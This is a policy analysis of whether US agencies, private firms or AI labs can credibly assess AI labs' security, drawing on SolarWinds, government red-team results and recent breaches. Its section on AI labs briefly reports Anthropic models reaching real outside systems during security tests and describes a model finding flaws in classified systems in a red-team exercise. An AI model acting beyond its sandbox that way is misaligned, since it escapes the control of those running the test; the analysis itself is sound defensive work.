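The Associated Press reported in March 2021 that the intruders had read the email of the acting secretary of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and of the department's cybersecurity staff, whose work included hunting for foreign hackers. Such a breach is especially embarrassing for a would-be assessor, because an intruder might learn from defenders' email what they have noticed. Commerce is the parent department of NIST, which now houses the testing centre CAISI. But the telecommunications office is a separate part of Commerce, no public account lists NIST among the victims, and CAISI did not yet exist.

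There is no public evidence that the SVR reached classified networks. Wales said the intruders' main aim, for many of the confirmed victims, seemed to be "sensitive but unclassified communications", and the Pentagon said in December 2020 that it had found no sign of a break-in on its networks. The method also makes access to classified networks less likely. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* explains that the intruders could send the back door instructions only if the network was connected to the internet. This evidence falls short of proof. GAO found that agencies had preserved widely varying amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect, and the CIA's experience with DevLAN showed that a theft from a secret network can go unnoticed for a long time.

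### How FireEye found it

FireEye, a security firm that investigates break-ins for other companies, was one of the victims. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, writes that such alerts are common when popular new phones come out. FireEye checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered the second phone.

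The company assigned about 100 people to investigate. On 8 December it announced that a state had probably broken in and that the intruders had taken some of the tools it uses to test clients' defences. It still did not know how they had entered. The earliest trace of them was on a SolarWinds server, so analysts took apart the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs. They had to read more than a million lines of low-level code. They found the back door, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the details the next day.

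At least two organisations had looked at suspicious Orion servers months before the intruders set off an alert at FireEye, although Mandia told senators that Orion was the last place anyone would look. That is a fair excuse for those who missed the intrusion, including FireEye before the alert. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, blocked a malicious program on its own Orion server on 5 October 2020 and told SolarWinds, but thought it was an isolated incident.

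The other was the Justice Department, which Wired reported in 2023 had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, then part of FireEye. They suspected a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers couldn't find one, and the inquiry petered out that summer. The department said it had told CISA at the time, while the NSA complained that nobody had told it. The government therefore had an early clue from one of its own networks, as did FireEye, which later became famous for discovering the breach.

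### What EINSTEIN could detect

EINSTEIN, the screening system that had also missed the intruders on OPM's network, had cost $6 billion by 2021, according to Route Fifty's *CISA lacks insights into agency network defenses* (2021). Its sensors sit where civilian agencies' networks meet the internet and compare the traffic with "signatures", patterns from earlier attacks. GAO's 2016 audit pointed out that EINSTEIN did not look for departures from a network's normal behaviour. Lawfare quotes a Senate committee that compared the system to police who have no fingerprints for a burglar they have never met.

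The SVR had prepared new servers and new code for this operation, so there was no signature to match. Congress had foreseen the problem and in 2015 ordered Homeland Security to improve EINSTEIN's detection, but Lawfare notes that three years later GAO thought the department was still years from detecting anomalies. GAO also found that the government's chief information officer had sent Congress a required report without saying how well the system detected advanced attackers or how it compared with commercial products.

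CISA official Matt Hartman told Federal News Network, in *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*, that EINSTEIN detected nothing until private companies supplied details of the back door. He said it then picked out suspicious traffic at a handful of agencies, which led to the discovery of further victims.

In its June 2021 reply to questions from Senator Wyden, CISA (2021) argued mainly that EINSTEIN was never meant to catch unknown threats and that commercial tools had missed this one too. The second point is mostly right, but Palo Alto Networks' own product blocked the program on one of the company's servers, a fact the company had reason to advertise. That product monitored what software did on the server itself, while EINSTEIN monitored only the network border. CISA told Wyden that it was urgently moving its own detection inside agencies' networks.

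More damagingly, CISA admitted that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the back door, and said it had seen networks where one did. The NSA and NIST had already published advice to block all traffic that a system doesn't need, including outgoing traffic, and SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to contact unknown servers. CISA could issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it thought dictating firewall settings across the government was impractical. It had also long advised agencies to divide their internal networks into separate parts, but could not say how many had done so.

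This is some of the better evidence for the NSA as a standard-setter, because its ordinary public advice would have stopped an elite Russian operation shortly after the back door became active. The SVR would no doubt have adapted if every target had followed the advice, and CISA cautioned that some agencies might not be able to follow it. Still, as at OPM, the written rules were better than the practice, and CISA, which was responsible for defending civilian networks, didn't know how wide the gap was. A lab could easily have the same gap. Model weights are large files, so one of the first things an assessor should do at a lab is test the limits on outgoing traffic by trying to send something out.

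### Incompetence, or a blind spot fixed by law?

General Paul Nakasone, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, gave the government's best explanation in March 2021, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the budgets of Special Operations Command and Cyber Command (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021). He said the trouble was that "we can't see all of the dots", not that the government had failed to connect them. KPBS (2021), reporting on his testimony, explained that the NSA by law collects intelligence only abroad. Foreign hackers know this, so they rent servers inside the United States and attack from there, as the SVR did using Amazon's servers and others. The FBI can investigate at home, but it needs a warrant, and by the time it has one the hackers may have moved.

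Nakasone did not ask for more power, telling senators that his authorities were "rightly outside of the country". Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reports that he repeated the point three weeks later. He and FBI Director Christopher Wray wanted companies to tell the government about break-ins. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them, though CISA took years to write the detailed rules.

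Wyden was unconvinced. He told the April hearing that the government needs no warrant to monitor its own networks, yet nobody had noticed the hacking of nine agencies.

Wyden's argument is stronger. The legal limit explains why the NSA didn't see what the SVR was doing on rented American servers. It doesn't explain why CISA missed the signals that agencies' own servers were sending, since EINSTEIN was already lawfully inspecting that traffic, or why no warning came from abroad, where the NSA was free to spy on the SVR while it planned the operation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, and one that large is hard to hide. Such spying has worked before, according to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group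 attack the State Department and warned the Americans. That group is generally thought to be behind the SolarWinds breach.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence questioned officials about the SolarWinds breach in a closed session in January 2021. The next month its new chairman, Senator Mark Warner, still wondered aloud whether the country would be "in the dark" without FireEye. The NSA may have had hints about the breach that it has never disclosed, but Warner's remark suggests otherwise.

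The failure was mostly neglect. GAO had described EINSTEIN's weakness four years earlier, and in late 2021 about 900 of the roughly 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010 were still open. "Incompetence" is too harsh a word, because nearly every security company in the world also missed the back door. Once CISA knew, it ordered civilian agencies to switch off the affected versions of Orion, and within 72 hours every agency that had reported using one had done so.

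The legal limits on NSA monitoring would also matter less at an AI lab than they did in 2020. The NSA cannot watch an American company's network on its own initiative, but an assessment would normally take place with the owner's consent. Between inspections, though, the lab would still lack the NSA's help, and an intruder working from a rented server in Virginia would be as hard for the agency to see as the SVR was.

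### The review that never happened

Nobody has published an independent official account of why the government missed the intrusion, although President Biden ordered one. His Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts loosely modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes, and required it to begin with the SolarWinds campaign.

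Homeland Security, which ran the board, set it up in February 2022 and assigned it a different first review, of a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The department explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. In 2024, ProPublica argued that a proper review might have exposed a weakness in Microsoft's login system that the intruders had exploited. A Microsoft employee said he had warned the company about the weakness years earlier. George Kurtz, the head of the security firm CrowdStrike, had told senators in 2021 that researchers publicly documented the intruders' technique in 2017.

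The department's reason is weak. GAO's report is useful on the response, but its stated aims were to summarise the incidents, describe what agencies did and collect their lessons, not to find out who should have caught the SVR sooner. The board had members from Homeland Security and the NSA, so it would have been examining some of its members' employers, and it had no power to compel testimony. Even so, its report on a later breach of Microsoft's email service was blunt, which makes the missing review harder to excuse.

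In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. An agency that wants to judge AI labs would be more credible if outsiders could read a frank study of its own biggest miss. They can read the CIA's report on DevLAN, but no such study exists for SolarWinds.

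### Intrusions since SolarWinds

State hackers have kept getting into federal systems, often through a supplier or a product at the edge of the network. Who noticed first has varied a good deal:

| Target | Way in | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State and Commerce email, 2023 | Forged Microsoft login tokens | State Department staff saw it in their logs |
| CISA's chemical-security system, January 2024 | Flaw in a remote-access product | CISA noticed within days |
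| Treasury, late 2024 | Stolen key belonging to a software supplier | The supplier told Treasury |
| The bank regulator OCC, 2023 to 2025 | Email administrator's account | Unusual activity, after more than a year |
| National Nuclear Security Administration and others, July 2025 | Flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint | A Dutch security firm spotted the wave of attacks |

The CISA and OCC cases are the closest parallels to an assessment of AI labs, because both agencies held findings about other organisations' weaknesses. CISA's system stored chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA said it had encrypted the data and found no sign that anyone had removed it, but it still had to warn the companies that an intruder might have seen their files.

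The OCC, which supervises national banks, did worse. In April 2025 it told Congress that intruders had been reading officials' email, including highly sensitive information about those banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had accessed about 100 accounts and some 150,000 messages, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reduced what they sent the regulator electronically. An assessor's breach can therefore damage its assessments by reducing the information it receives. Banks have to deal with their regulator even if they distrust its security, but an AI lab in a voluntary scheme could stop sending information.

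Several other breaches came to light in 2025. The SharePoint attacks reached Homeland Security and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, though the Energy Department said the effect on the nuclear agency was minimal. In August, Homeland Security announced that an intruder at FEMA, its disaster agency, had taken no sensitive data, but internal documents reported a month later indicated that the intruder had stolen employees' records. Hackers also got into the federal courts' electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents. The New York Times reported that Russia was at least partly responsible, and Politico reported that the hackers had used weaknesses the courts had known about since 2020.

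That October the networking company F5, whose equipment many agencies use, disclosed that state hackers had gained long-term access to the system where it develops its products and had taken some source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. F5 found no sign that they had altered its code or its build process, but they had been close to the kind of system that the SolarWinds hackers tampered with. Biden had tried to reduce this risk by making federal suppliers vouch for how they build software. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the common requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

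Less is public about the breaches of autumn 2026, in systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, among others. If the intruders used the AI tool Artex against the spy agencies' system, as the New York Times reported, defenders have another reason to stop relying on malware signatures. An AI tool can probably write slightly different code for each victim, which took the SVR a large team in 2020.

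### Has detection improved?

The government's ability to detect intrusions has improved somewhat since SolarWinds, but unevenly. The best evidence is the State Department's detection of a breach in 2023. Its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access and had paid Microsoft extra for the detailed logs it required. They noticed the intruders about a month after the break-in began, before Microsoft did. In May 2025, government investigators asked Cisco to look into attacks on its firewalls, which led to the discovery of new flaws and an emergency directive from CISA that September. In both cases, government staff found a capable state attacker without first being alerted by a private company, as they had been by FireEye in 2020.

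Other agencies have bought better tools without using them well. CISA described a 2024 case in which intruders spent three weeks in a civilian agency's network. The agency had monitoring software of the kind CISA recommended after SolarWinds, but staff were not reviewing its alerts continuously, and one of the servers the intruders entered lacked the software. GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the government's deadline for keeping proper logs. Poor logging had also hampered the SolarWinds investigation. CISA then lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

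Nobody can work out a detection rate from these cases, because they exclude intrusions that agencies missed entirely. A lab can learn more from how much results differed between agencies under the same rules. The State Department had people who looked at their logs and knew what was normal. A lab choosing an assessor might do well to ask which team would come and what that team had caught on its own network.

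## How well government red teams find weaknesses in government systems

The five breaches mostly show how well government bodies defend themselves, but a lab choosing a tester would also want to know how good their people are at attacking. Official red teams regularly break into the government's own systems, and the results that have been published are direct evidence of this skill. None of those results isolates the NSA's testers, so they are only indirect evidence about the agency most often proposed as an assessor.

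### New weapons, 2012 to 2017

The best-known results come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed reports of Defense Department tests on weapons still under development. Nearly every major programme tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws an enemy could have used to disrupt the weapon's mission. GAO did not name the weapons and cautioned that the department may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

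The test teams looked for the easiest way in, then moved through the system, gaining more access rights. One two-person team got in within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and watched the operators' screens in real time. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to keep going.

Few of these successes took much skill. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed them when installing the software, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, since a determined attacker could spend months trying to get in. That is fair, but guessing a password in nine seconds is also very weak evidence of a team's skill.

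Weapon system operators were mostly bad at noticing red team attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. The intrusion alarm on one system was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. Operators of another system didn't suspect an attack when a team forced it to restart, because it often crashed anyway.

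Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never been tested. Asked for evidence, officials at one agency listed the controls they had installed. Others complained that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received design details an enemy wouldn't have. Test organisations and NSA officials disagreed, saying that real attackers aren't held to a tester's deadline or budget and that the design details partly make up for those limits. Their argument is stronger. An AI lab might well raise the same complaint, but a state that badly wanted its weights could probably get design details from an insider.

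### Stronger defences and thinner teams

The Pentagon's test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also pays for red teams to play the enemy in military exercises. It has assessed commands' networks this way since 2003 and publishes a summary every year.

DOT&E's findings have changed less than one might expect. MeriTalk reported that some red teams were finding it harder to get in during the 2018 fiscal year, but that DOT&E thought foreign attackers were improving faster than the defences. ExecutiveGov reported that DOT&E also saw a gap between its red teams' abilities and those of advanced attackers. For 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covered 49 assessments and reported that lasting shortages of staff and money limited tests against teams that could imitate a state.

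The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that the outer defences worked at most of the commands and services tested that year, and that defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its goal. Teams that did get inside generally succeeded. But the red teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years, and DOT&E expected replacing them to take many more years. The newest edition, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), again says that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access and that they need more resources.

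A falling success rate could mean that the defences have improved or that the teams have got worse, and the public reports contain evidence for both. Similarly, if a government team tried and failed to steal a lab's weights, the lab couldn't tell how much its defences had contributed to the failure without knowing who was on the team.

The teams also have skill gaps in areas where a lab would most need their help. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists cloud systems and the use of AI in attack and defence among the areas where test teams need more expertise. In 2023 the Pentagon couldn't independently test the commercial clouds that held some of its classified data because it had too little access to the companies' infrastructure, even though its main cloud contracts required such tests. An assessor visiting a lab that rents its computers would need the cloud company's cooperation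 as well as the lab's.

In some respects the teams' methods are getting closer to those a state attacker would use. In the 2025 fiscal year the office ran six long campaigns, in which red teams stay on networks for much longer than the week or two of a normal exercise. It also sent teams to break into buildings on nine occasions. They found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder reach the computers inside, and the same skill would be useful in assessing a data centre.

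The office that organises this work is much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By that September the number had risen to 45. GAO found in 2026 that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cuts affected the people who plan and evaluate tests, not the red teams directly, but a lab that depended on regular government assessments would be vulnerable to similar cuts.

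According to the annual report, the Army also began a full assessment in 2025 of whether its own test organisations protect the systems and data they handle. The assessment covers their buildings, networks and staff, and the Army will be the first of the services to do this. That seems late, since the services have long collected lists of flaws in American weapons.

### Five months inside a civilian agency

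The most detailed public account of a government red team comes from CISA, which has legal authority to test civilian agencies with or without their permission. In early 2023 it began a SILENTSHIELD exercise against a large, unnamed agency. In these exercises, the team imitates state hackers for months without warning the security staff, then reveals itself and helps them improve.

The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. This gave it access to one part of the network, but it could get no further from there, and it used a phishing email to get into the main part. There it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts, and nobody had changed them in over eight years. The team gained control of the whole main network and access to the agency's most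 sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

From there the team crossed into an outside partner's network. CISA notes that ordinary tests rarely look for such routes, partly because the networks have different owners and legal agreements hinder testing across them.

After five months the team told the agency's security centre what it had been doing. Security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the one in the first phishing email, but staff didn't always read the alerts. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on their servers without the security centre knowing, but the red team could see them investigating and moved elsewhere. CISA's summary says that defenders had not detected the team, which is slightly too strong.

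The agency's monitoring also failed to flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the team's tools produced in a single afternoon. Someone stealing a frontier model's weights would probably have to move far more data than that.

The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods, and a new team with different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. A lab that has only faced its own red team may have the same weakness. This is a good reason to bring in outside testers, though they could just as well come from a private firm.

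### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

In both the weapons tests and the CISA exercise, the testers were better at finding flaws than the owners were at fixing them. One team testing weapons found that a programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's error. Another team exploited 10 flaws that earlier testers had reported. OPM's managers had similarly ignored their auditors' warnings.

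CISA's team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. A thorough investigation of the affected servers would have revealed the red team, but the agency didn't do one. An unknown third party exploited the same flaw around that time, though CISA doesn't make clear whether this was at the same agency.

Results were better when the testers stayed to help. CISA's team met the agency's technical staff every week for about three months but didn't tell them which machines it had taken over, so they had to learn to find the intrusion themselves. The agency then removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts used by programs, not people), rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and began controlling what its servers could send to the internet. The Pentagon's test office likewise said in 2023 that commands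 almost always did better when it assessed them again. A single inspection followed by a report therefore looks like a poor way to improve a lab's security, though repeat visits don't guarantee repairs either, as the programme with 19 unfixed flaws shows.

A government tester would also have less authority at a lab than at a federal agency. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a 2024 test of a critical-infrastructure organisation, which CISA carried out at that organisation's request. A lab could likewise invite the testers in and then decide for itself what to fix.

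### Mythos and the classified systems

The most dramatic claim about government testing comes from Senator Mark Warner, who said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June and attributed it to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. People on social media then took the quotation out of context to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA.

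On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) says this happened in a red-team exercise, not an outside breach. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* also describes the break-in as controlled.

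The official's account supports Warner's claim that there was a test but claims less about the result. Finding a vulnerability is easier than breaking in, because other defences may stop an attacker from using it. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The public doesn't know which systems the model attacked, what access it had at the start or how much people helped it. IBTimes UK took Warner to mean nearly every system on which the NSA had tried the model, but nobody has said how many systems that was.

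More than 100 security specialists and executives told the administration in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were not disputing Warner's account. If they are right, his claim is more worrying, because other models could presumably do the same to classified systems.

The letter protested a government order. On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the administration told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, but said officials' security concern did not warrant the step. The Associated Press does not connect the order with the classified test, so the order shouldn't count as confirmation of Warner's claim. None of these accounts mentions whether the agencies have fixed what Mythos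 found.

If Warner's version is roughly right, earlier testing had not made these systems secure. Officials had presumably accredited most of them, as the CIA had accredited DevLAN. Either earlier testers had missed flaws that a model could find in hours, or they had reported the flaws and the owners had done nothing. Only the first would count against the government's testers, and the public evidence doesn't show which happened.

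The case also makes it harder to tell how much of the skill was the government's. The government could arrange access to classified networks, but much of the ability to find the flaws came from a private lab's model. Anthropic can use Mythos to look for flaws in its own network without the NSA's help. The agency could still add knowledge of how foreign services choose their targets and combine hacking with human spies, but none of these tests measured that.

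### What the testers missed

Nobody knows how many flaws these teams overlooked. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapons, because the tests were too limited. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Some testers were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on, or to approach through classified networks. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate ability, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. The test office has found that longer tests generally reveal more flaws, so the short ones must be missing some.

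An organisation could estimate how many flaws a red team misses by planting flaws in a system and counting how many the team finds, or by sending in two teams separately and comparing their lists. None of the published results includes anything like this. The gap matters more for a judge than for a tester. A team that finds a way into a lab has shown that the lab is insecure, even if it missed other ways in. But if the team finds nothing, a judge who wants to pass the lab has to know how often that team misses flaws.

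Most of the red teams' successes also came against systems with old passwords, missing patches or alarms that nobody read. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or below RAND's security level 3 (SL3), so they may have some ordinary weaknesses too, and a competent government team could probably help them now. There is much less evidence that one could help a lab approaching SL5, where supporters think the agencies are most needed. Some Pentagon networks would make a fairer comparison, because red teams have attacked and defenders have strengthened parts of them several times, but the detailed results are classified.

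## The security record of private testers, civilian institutes and AI labs

If the agencies' breaches disqualify them, someone else has to assess the labs. The main alternatives are private security firms, large technology companies, the labs themselves and civilian testing institutes. Most of these have also had serious security failures, though some handled the aftermath better than the NSA or the CIA did.

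### FireEye's stolen tools and the NSA's

The 2020 theft of FireEye's hacking tools is the closest private parallel to the Shadow Brokers case. Hackers got into the company's network through SolarWinds' software and took the tools its red team used to test clients' defences, which the team had done for more than 15 years. FireEye (2020) said the tools ranged from simple scripts for scouting a network to complete attack frameworks, and that many were already public. None of them exploited a zero-day.

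FireEye announced the theft about two weeks after it began investigating. MSSP Alert's *State-Sponsored Hackers Steal FireEye Red Team Security Testing, Assessment Tools* reports that the announcement came in a filing to the stock-market regulator. On the same day, FireEye published ways to detect the tools and a list of the known flaws that people should patch first. Washington Examiner's *FireEye cybersecurity firm’s ‘Red Team’ tools hacked in ‘state-sponsored attack’* quotes FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying there were more than 300 of these countermeasures. Mandia did not know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them.

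The NSA was much slower than FireEye to disclose. Reuters reported that it knew for about three years that some of its tools might be exposed, and that it kept quiet apart from a late warning to Microsoft. The NSA's tools were used in WannaCry and NotPetya, whereas FireEye said in its announcement that it had seen nobody using its tools.

This comparison somewhat favors FireEye, because its tools were less dangerous. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2020) says that the US government builds purpose-made digital weapons, while FireEye had mostly built its tools from malware it had seen in other people's attacks. FireEye could therefore publish countermeasures without revealing much. If the NSA had done the same, it would have shown foreign governments how it was spying on them. That is a fair reason for not telling the public, but the agency could have warned Cisco privately.

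FireEye's shares fell by more than a tenth the day after it disclosed its breach. A private tester that depends on its reputation has a strong reason to keep quiet about a breach, so others may not be as frank as FireEye was.

A lab would worry more about its own test results than about the tester's tools. Mandia said the intruders mainly sought information about certain government clients. He had seen no evidence that they had taken data from the main systems that held FireEye's consulting records, but the investigation was at an early stage.

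### More recent breaches of security firms

In 2025 intruders stole firewall settings that customers of SonicWall, an American firewall maker, had backed up with the company. These settings are somewhat like an assessor's findings, because a thief could use them as a guide to a customer's defences. In September SonicWall said the intruders had reached the backups for fewer than 5% of its firewalls. Three weeks later it admitted that they had reached the backups of every customer who used the service. It eventually attributed the theft to a state.

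A month before SonicWall's first announcement, hackers stole customer records from several security firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, which sells software for finding weaknesses. They got in through a chatbot supplier connected to the firms' sales databases. The stolen data was mostly contact details and support messages, so the harm was probably modest. But a lab that hired one of these firms would also have been relying on the chatbot supplier, perhaps without knowing it.

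Independence is another problem. FireEye's investigators and testers now work for Google, which bought their business in 2022, after it was renamed Mandiant. Mandiant could hardly assess Google's AI lab independently, and OpenAI might hesitate to give a rival's subsidiary a list of ways into its network.

### Microsoft and the review board

Large technology companies have a good claim to expertise because they defend enormous networks and see a great deal of state hacking. They also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would often be judging a lab it has a stake in or competes with.

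Microsoft has a poor security record. The Cyber Safety Review Board spent seven months investigating how Chinese hackers broke into the company's email service in 2023. The hackers read hundreds of mailboxes, including those of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to SC Media's *Review board slams Microsoft’s lax security practices and culture*. They used a 2016 Microsoft signing key, which the company should already have retired, to forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft could not determine how they had obtained the key.

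The US Cyber Safety Review Board's summary called the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the hackers.

Fortune (2024) reported that the board also accused Microsoft of a lack of sincerity about what it knew. In September 2023 the company had said publicly that the key probably leaked in a file left over from a software crash. It later realised it had no evidence for this, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. This is worse for a would-be assessor than the theft, because an assessor's main job is to report accurately what is secure.

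The board also warned of a separate Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email, source code and internal systems, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft blamed the intrusion on the group behind the SolarWinds operation.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified. The company expanded the Secure Future Initiative, a repair programme begun in November 2023. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had been working on the programme full time and that it had moved important signing keys into better-protected systems. It counted five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11.

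These look like the right repairs, and Microsoft was more candid in reporting that most objectives were unfinished than the NSA was in its first claims about its own repairs after Snowden. But the figures are Microsoft's own. The NSA's claims also looked good until Defense Department auditors tried the doors of its server racks, and nobody has published a comparable outside check on Microsoft. The review board could have done one, but the Trump administration had already dismissed its members. In July 2025, state hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the company's first patch had not fully fixed.

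The review reflects better on government assessors than on Microsoft, because a panel that included officials from several agencies correctly identified a powerful company's failures and published them.

### AI labs judging themselves

For now, the labs mostly judge their own security. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His administration has not said how it will check whether the companies are policing themselves.

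In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. But employees' discussions are a likely place to find the "algorithmic secrets" that worry Aschenbrenner. He worked at OpenAI at the time and wrote to the board after the breach to argue that the company was not doing enough to stop China from stealing its secrets.

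The Google case involved an insider. Between May 2022 and April 2023 the engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founding another. According to the indictment, Google did not question him about his uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after he started, and a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

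A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and later sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October.

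Given the ruling, the case should not count as a proven state operation, which may make it more embarrassing for Google. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding still got the documents out of one of the world's best-defended companies. He did not take model weights, which would have been harder to move unnoticed.

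Anthropic's failure in April 2026 came through a supplier. On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says the company gave about 50 partners access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model the same day, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, they kept using it regularly until Bloomberg reported their access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems had been affected.

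These people could use Mythos but did not get its weights, so the incident is little evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weights. It does show a weakness in how the company controlled access through its suppliers. The OPM hackers had also used a contractor's credentials to get in.

In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. A partner had built the tests, which should not have been connected to the internet.

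### Have foreign spies already penetrated every lab?

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the State Department, claimed in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* that foreign spies have already penetrated all the leading American labs. The claim rests mostly on interviews, many with unnamed people, including lab staff and former intelligence officials. Gladstone has published no technical evidence of a break-in at each lab.

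Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that he expected state hackers had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies. He guessed that most labs were then between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale, near where the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic's security team had two people working part time when he left and a few dozen people by the time of his talk.

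Ladish's best argument is that victims never detect most state attacks. He says most names on target lists in leaked NSA records have never been publicly identified as victims. That is suggestive, but the lists show only whom the NSA wanted to hack, and some victims may have detected the attack without disclosing it.

The public evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Gladstone's. A capable state could probably have got into any of the labs, and it would be surprising if none had tried. Whether one has succeeded at every lab is unknown, possibly even to the labs.

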